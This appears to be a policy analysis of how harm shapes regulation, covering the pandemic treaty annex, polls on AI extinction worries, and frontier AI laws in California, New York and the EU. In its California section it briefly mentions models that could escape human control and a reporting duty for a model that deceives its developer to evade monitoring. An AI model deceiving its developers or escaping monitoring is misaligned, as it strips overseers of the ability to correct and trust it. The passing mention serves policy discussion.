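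The agreement obliges countries to improve their surveillance of new diseases, plan for prevention and protect health workers. The website Think Global Health describes it as the first international agreement that obliges countries to work toward manufacturing medical products in more places. Phrases such as "as appropriate" soften many of these duties. The text also states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, although opponents had often claimed it would.

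Its most concrete promise depends on the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS), which does not yet exist. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

Governments left the rules of this exchange to an annex. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt it, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 ratifications, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The annex was due in May 2026, but countries asked for more time, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new deadline is May 2027.

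The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* quotes one expert who thought its absence might have helped, because an administration hostile to global health might have stopped the others from agreeing. The absence is still a serious loss, because American companies develop and make many of the products that the system is supposed to distribute, and other governments cannot commit those companies to taking part.

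The remaining countries disagree mainly about what those who share pathogens will get in return. At the ninth round of talks in November 2026, the African countries called access and benefits "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). They proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Others think manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences without the system. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only "when they can see what comes back".

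These demands come from experience of the last pandemic. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated, while rich countries were giving third doses. When scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned travellers from the region. Because of the pandemic, almost every government wanted a treaty, but poorer countries also learned not to rely on goodwill. Indonesia's delegate said in November that no country wants its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

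Negotiators also have difficult technical questions to settle. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told delegations that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the November round made considerable progress but reached no agreement, and that further rounds are planned for January, February and March 2027.

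The agreement could still succeed despite the delay. The test ban came nine years after the Lucky Dragon incident, and as of December 2026, less than seven years have passed since the pandemic began. But pressure on negotiators is more likely to weaken than grow unless another outbreak revives it. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), a negotiator who helped shape the original agreement was already warning about lost momentum.

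### When harm helps a treaty

In these cases, the amount of harm predicts very little about whether governments agree to a treaty. It seems to matter more whether the governments whose consent is essential can remove the harm without giving up much that they value. The superpowers could move their nuclear tests underground, and chemical companies could sell a different gas. The conventions that governments adopted five months after Chernobyl required even less, mainly that they report accidents. A working pandemic treaty would require companies and rich countries to give up scarce vaccines when their own citizens most want them, and no substitute product makes that easier.

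Harm can also reveal conflicts between countries' interests. A thinner ozone layer threatened people in rich and poor countries, but poor countries still wanted money before they would give up CFCs. COVID-19 threatened everyone too, but some countries got vaccines many months before others, and both groups remember the delay. A disaster that harms some countries more than others, or that some can pay to avoid, may make them all want a treaty but leave them further apart on its terms.

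A treaty is also easier to reach when fewer countries have to agree. Three governments could end most atmospheric testing, and a few countries made most of the world's CFCs. A dangerous new virus could appear almost anywhere, so a system for sharing pathogens needs nearly every country to take part. A treaty on advanced AI would need fewer countries, as long as only a few can build the most capable systems, but the dispute over inspections in the test ban talks is a less encouraging precedent.

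Harm helped regulation most when governments already had an agreement or proposal to build on. In response to the ozone hole, governments went from a 50% cut to a complete ban within three years because the protocol, its schedule and its procedure for revision were in place when the evidence arrived. The missile crisis helped bring about a partial test ban that the Americans had first proposed three years earlier. When COVID-19 struck, binding health regulations required governments to report outbreaks, but there was no agreed system for exchanging pathogens and vaccines. Governments have had to design one as the memory of the emergency fades.

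## Warnings of human extinction from AI, in polls and experiments

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI developers to pause work on the largest systems for at least six months. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building some of the most capable systems.

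The 2023 signatories warned of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They had mainly arguments and forecasts, whereas campaigners against nuclear tests could point to strontium in baby teeth. Heads of government were discussing the signatories' warnings within months, but three years later few voters treated AI as a priority.

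### Widespread worry, low priority

YouGov first asked Americans about extinction from AI on April 3, 2023, soon after the pause letter. Of the 20,810 adults who answered, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The share fell to 43% that November and 39% in March 2024, according to YouGov (2024). It reached a low of 36% late that year, in a poll that the trade publication MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

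Chance is very unlikely to explain the ten-point fall, but the later rise is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

only just below the measured rise of 6. Even if the rise was real, it only brought concern back to its level of late 2023, although AI had improved greatly in the meantime.

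The American series starts too late to show the pause letter's effect, but British polls have an earlier baseline. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports polls that asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share picking robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the May 2023 statement. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for AI rose by 20 points to 64%. ChatGPT came out between the last two polls, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the statement. Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

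In an April 2023 experiment on the pause letter, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported a six-month pause, randomly giving each of them one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question left out the letter, 61% when it described the letter and the signatories' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, chance could easily produce differences this small. Most people favoured a pause whether or not the question mentioned the warning, though some had presumably heard of it already.

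It is easy to say one is "somewhat concerned", and in the same survey 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Fewer people worried about extinction in general (43%) than about extinction by AI (46%), even though the first includes the second, so naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the question is ambiguous because it mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be.

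Voters show much less of this worry when pollsters ask about their priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction and are percentages of all voters.

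| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% (2 ÷ 27) of voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% (4 ÷ 73) of other voters. Rounding could move either figure by a few points, so believing extinction likely made little or no difference to whether voters prioritized AI. Most of the few voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons.

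Other polls from the first half of 2026 had similar results. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July, no more than 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology, and AI had no category of its own. Yet in a poll taken on almost the same days as The Argument's, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

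Support for regulation was just as broad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change within the margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Most respondents took part in both rounds, and their answers shifted by a similar amount, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise.

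The Argument's staff think that AI will remain a theoretical danger for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and one of them worried that it would take a crisis to change that. Jain compared AI with abortion, saying that polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison is plausible but speculative. Voters may also leave AI out of their top two issues because they think that extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can do much about it. In YouGov's survey of April 2023, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years.

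### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Some critics thought these warnings would draw attention away from damage that AI was already causing. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, examines that editorial. If the editors were right, concern about extinction would reduce concern about biased software, false information and lost jobs.

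Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

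Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18 points on the capability scale. The second experiment gives the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But there was no drop in the third and largest experiment.

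The 0.42-point drop is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. By the usual standard, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of finding one anyway, so 69 such tests would produce about

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

false alarms on average. The researchers therefore adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the probability of seeing a drop this large by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

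In all groups of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Surprisingly, they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. People may have given any serious harm a high score, or may not have taken the existential outcomes literally.

The experiments are good evidence against the fear that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, at least after a single reading of a few headlines. They also suggest that such warnings have a limited effect, since people came to see AI as more dangerous but stayed most worried about the same dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether the effect lasted or whether AI became a higher political priority for anyone.

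### A contest between messages

People who campaign on AI want to know which warnings move the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call every message important. Analysts can score the answers in several ways, the simplest of which is

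score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown.

A message that people chose as best in 40% of its showings and as worst in 15% would score 0.40 − 0.15 = +0.25. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared a little over three times per person and about 3,500 times across the study.

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

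These scores show only which messages people preferred to the others. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. The test could give identical scores in a country where each message would get about half the population to sign a petition and in one where no message would persuade more than one person in a hundred, if the order of the messages were the same.

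Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask people about their support for any policy before and after reading, and had no control group that read nothing. The extinction warning came last, but this does not show that it has no effect or drives people away. Their method therefore does not support their conclusion that such messages "fail to mobilize concern or action". Hoes and Gilardi, who did have a control group, found that extinction headlines increased concern.

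Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner might write. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about zero. Job messages may also be weaker outside the test than their first place suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a reason for political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

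The researchers have an interest in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes through a five-country survey that June, and the paper is partly a guide to running a campaign. But they also accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws against it, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction message look bad. They hope people mobilised by harms to jobs or children will support measures such as safety tests and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit a campaign might instead end with age limits on chatbots.

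The data on Google searches are suggestive at best, because searches show curiosity, and people who want a law have little need to look it up. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the time of the May 2023 statement but stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the August 2025 reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

### An evening at Harvard

A headline or a one-line message gives people little reason to change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when an audience heard the argument at length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the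 physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections and drawing out his case. The audience asked questions afterward.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, which makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole bracket.

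Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people.

The audience was unusual in that 93% agreed with the wording of the May 2023 statement before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of a similar risk was 5%, although the question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

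The authors were also the speaker and the moderator, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left because the talk did not impress them. Nobody surveyed a comparison group or asked the audience again months later. The results are still good evidence that people can engage with the idea of extinction, at least if they are curious enough to attend a lecture about it.

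### Why extinction moves fewer voters

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public, but acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that these reasons apply to AI. The polls and experiments allow a rough test of each.

Trippenbach and colleagues first suggest that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their existing beliefs and avoid the subject. But people readily think about other ways for humanity to die. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of Americans picked nuclear war as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, while 16% picked AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also outscored messages about inequality, which have much less to do with death. Focus group participants talked about death even when discussing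 children, bringing up the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war is different because everyone has seen pictures of Hiroshima. If so, the obstacle is a lack of familiar examples more than a fear of death.

The next proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while most people would guess far less. This could explain why they think of dangerous AI as remote. But the same mistake should make them underestimate how fast AI will replace workers, and the messages about jobs did best of all. Americans also do not seem to think that AI is developing slowly, since 65% say it is advancing too quickly. They may still misunderstand compounding, but their answer makes a general failure to notice the speed of change less likely.

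The third explanation, that extinction by AI lacks any personal reference point, fits the evidence better. It would explain why messages about jobs and children succeeded, and why Annenberg found that opinion changed on nearby data centres but hardly at all on regulation in general. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Young people were also much more worried than old people, which may explain part of the gap.

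"Personal" is a loose term here, however. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though many of them must have retired, and messages about children also did well with people who had none. Polls suggest that most of the worry about jobs is about other people's jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Yet in June 2025, YouGov found that only 35% of American workers worried about losing their own job or hours because of AI, the same share as two years earlier.

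A familiar type of harm may matter more than a personal one. Most adults have seen a factory close, a child in trouble or film of a nuclear explosion, and can easily imagine AI causing something similar. This effect is close to the availability heuristic and would explain why nuclear war frightens people who have never lived through one.

A simpler explanation is that people reasonably give more attention to dangers they think likely, and far more people expect AI to reduce jobs than expect it to cause extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are consistent with this. Perceived likelihood probably explains much of the difference between messages, but not the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher.

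### The audience in government

The case that the warnings mattered is much stronger for politicians than for voters. Days after the May 2023 statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used the statement's comparison when he responded to reports that AI posed an existential risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars". He said the government was "looking very carefully at this". *Big bang, low bar* describes how the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

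Governments did all this although no AI catastrophe had occurred. The release of ChatGPT and the speed of progress had made them pay attention to AI regardless of the two statements, so it is hard to say what they would have done without them. But ministers talked specifically about extinction because of who had signed the statements. A politician could not easily dismiss a warning signed by the heads of the leading companies.

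*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and urged policymakers not to let them distract from immediate problems. The committee accepted, however, that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

Persuading officials first made some sense, because research cited by Trippenbach and colleagues finds that elites and institutions largely decide what happens to an issue when the public gives it low priority. In 2023 this helped those warning about extinction. The researchers thought that by 2025 it helped the technology lobby and an American administration that wanted fewer rules, since neither had much to fear from voters over AI.

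## Laws for frontier AI passed before a catastrophe

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, before any such model caused a catastrophe. These laws contradict the claim that governments regulate only after visible damage, but the American ones are much milder than their sponsors first wanted. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later. New York's governor then insisted on rewriting her state's bill to resemble California's.

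### The bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters that had not yet happened. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him objecting to a habit of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

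Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would check its compliance every year.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047 in letters to lawmakers, and that more than 130 startup founders warned it could "kill California tech". OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey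 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did a group of employees at leading AI companies.

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted most of its proposals but was reluctant to reduce early enforcement as much as it wanted, according to The Nation (2024). Even the strict bill was partly reactive, because the final text reserved the largest fines for violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat, although the state could ask a court to intervene sooner.

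### A veto that asked for evidence

The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on what he called "specific, known risks".

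Newsom's complaints about the scope of SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. The new law was at least as focused on large developers, since it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also did not separate risky uses from harmless ones. The bigger changes were stronger evidence of danger and lighter requirements for companies.

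On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited experts to advise the state. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but found growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons and could escape human control.

Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Like the measurements of strontium in St. Louis baby teeth, these results were evidence of a growing danger that legislators could cite without having to identify a victim.

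Public pressure explains less of SB 53's passage, since the public was far more divided about generative AI than legislators were about the bill. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The final votes on SB 53 were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

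### What California gave up

The table compares SB 1047 with the text of the 2025 law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published and followed, but the company sets its own standards |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model and its risks |
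| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
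| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and be able to shut down their computing | No duty |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and many contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the fines ($1 million ÷ $500 million).

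SB 53 did add one useful requirement, that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. These models may be more advanced than any on sale.

The new bill also became weaker in the legislature. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to require yearly outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), but the final law does not require them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the late changes followed talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff would not tell the newspaper who had made particular edits.

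The legislature also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July version included any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Under the final law, a company must report a theft or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses fall outside this definition, and it is unclear whether the law covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

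Companies had little reason to fight the remaining duties. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do voluntarily. The law makes those promises harder to abandon, because the state can fine a large company that breaks its own published plan. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, but outsiders can then see that its plan is weaker than its rivals'.

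SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California city therefore cannot regulate how developers manage these risks, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977.

### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

People who want regulators to wait argue that nobody yet knows which dangers of frontier AI are real. Rules written now may address the wrong danger, hold back useful products and, as Newsom warned, give the public a false sense of security. After a harm appears, legislators can see what caused it and write a narrower rule.

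This works badly if the first clear evidence is an irreversible disaster. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly jump. The evidence dilemma adds a concern to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology may improve faster than governments can respond.

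Bommasani and colleagues reply that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. They argue that people could predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode. The comparison overstates how well AI harms can be forecast, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, while Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of evaluating AI as immature. They are more convincing when they recommend simulations, tests and historical comparisons as partial substitutes for observed harm.

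Their better reply is that regulation can produce the missing evidence. AI companies know most about what their models can do, and they may have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on the harm its products did. If legislators wait for evidence without requiring companies to disclose it, the companies largely control how long the wait lasts. Rules on testing, disclosure and incident reporting are useful even if the dangers turn out to be small, because legislators can then learn that stricter rules are unnecessary.

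SB 53 only partly follows this reasoning. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds, so outsiders may find the results hard to compare, and no independent auditor has to check them. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and California's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027. The reporting rule also leaves out many of the near misses that would be most informative before a disaster. The case for gathering evidence supports a stronger law, including the audits that the legislature removed.

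### New York follows California

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul thought its duties were too broad and vague. In December she sent back a draft that replaced the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislative leaders at first refused her draft but won back some provisions, City & State (2025) reports.

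Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The legislature had already agreed to amend the bill. The agreement cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

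The amended New York law is still somewhat stricter than California's. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, as the same firm explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster, another law firm, takes a milder view of the rewrite. Its *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the main transparency duties survived and that the rewrite weakened them chiefly by covering fewer developers.

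### Europe's stronger rules

The EU AI Act at first had little to do with frontier models. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme well because the same model could write poems, give medical advice or screen job applicants. Governments had already discussed general-purpose systems, but ChatGPT made them a central issue in the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific requirements for the models behind such products.

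France, Germany and Italy pushed that November for companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed in December to keep binding duties but to reserve the strictest for the most powerful models. Developers of general-purpose models must usually document them, inform companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can also consider other criteria.

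These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of

0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million,

compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European rules show that a legislature can agree on more than disclosure without a catastrophe, although the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

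The rules for high-risk uses were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which already had identifiable victims.

*Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Commission had come to treat regulation as an obstacle to competitiveness, partly under pressure from the Trump administration and technology companies. Its survey in six countries found that citizens did not want deregulation, but their support for regulation evidently did not protect the timetable. The frontier rules may have survived better because they apply to a few very large developers, many of them American, while the high-risk rules would burden businesses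 across Europe.

### Officials changed their minds without a disaster

A survey of American local officials also suggests that policymakers can come to favour regulation before a disaster. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

| Share who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
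|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

If both groups were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the overall change would be

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 504) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a rise of 18. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

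ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other influences, and the second survey came soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. But no AI catastrophe occurred between the two surveys. Using a capable product, or reading about one, may have made the technology seem real when earlier forecasts had not.

The officials' support also committed them to little. Most of them (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Their support, like that of voters, is therefore weak evidence that the issue was a priority for them.

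### Do early laws have to be light?

The American cases suggest that AI laws pass before a catastrophe only after legislators remove most of what companies dislike. California and New York both dropped their highest fines, and California also gave up audits and the power to block a release. But SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature by large majorities and failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, people would now cite California as proof that strict rules can pass before a catastrophe.

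A law's cost to those who can block it explains its passage better than the lightness of its requirements alone. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was strict, but manufacturers could comply cheaply. SB 53 added little cost because the leading companies had already promised to do much of what it required. The European duties cost companies more, but few of those companies are European.

A disaster may affect how strict a law is more than whether it passes. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, for example, Congress added advance checks to its drug bill. Wiener, who had no comparable disaster to point to, did not keep his proposed audits or his ban on unreasonably risky releases.

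A light law can prepare for a stricter one if it includes a way to tighten the rules, as the Montreal Protocol did. New York's regulator may be able to do some of this tightening through its rulemaking powers. California's law requires an annual review, starting in January 2027, but only of which models and companies it should cover. To add audits or a shutdown requirement, the legislature would have to pass another bill and the governor would have to sign it.

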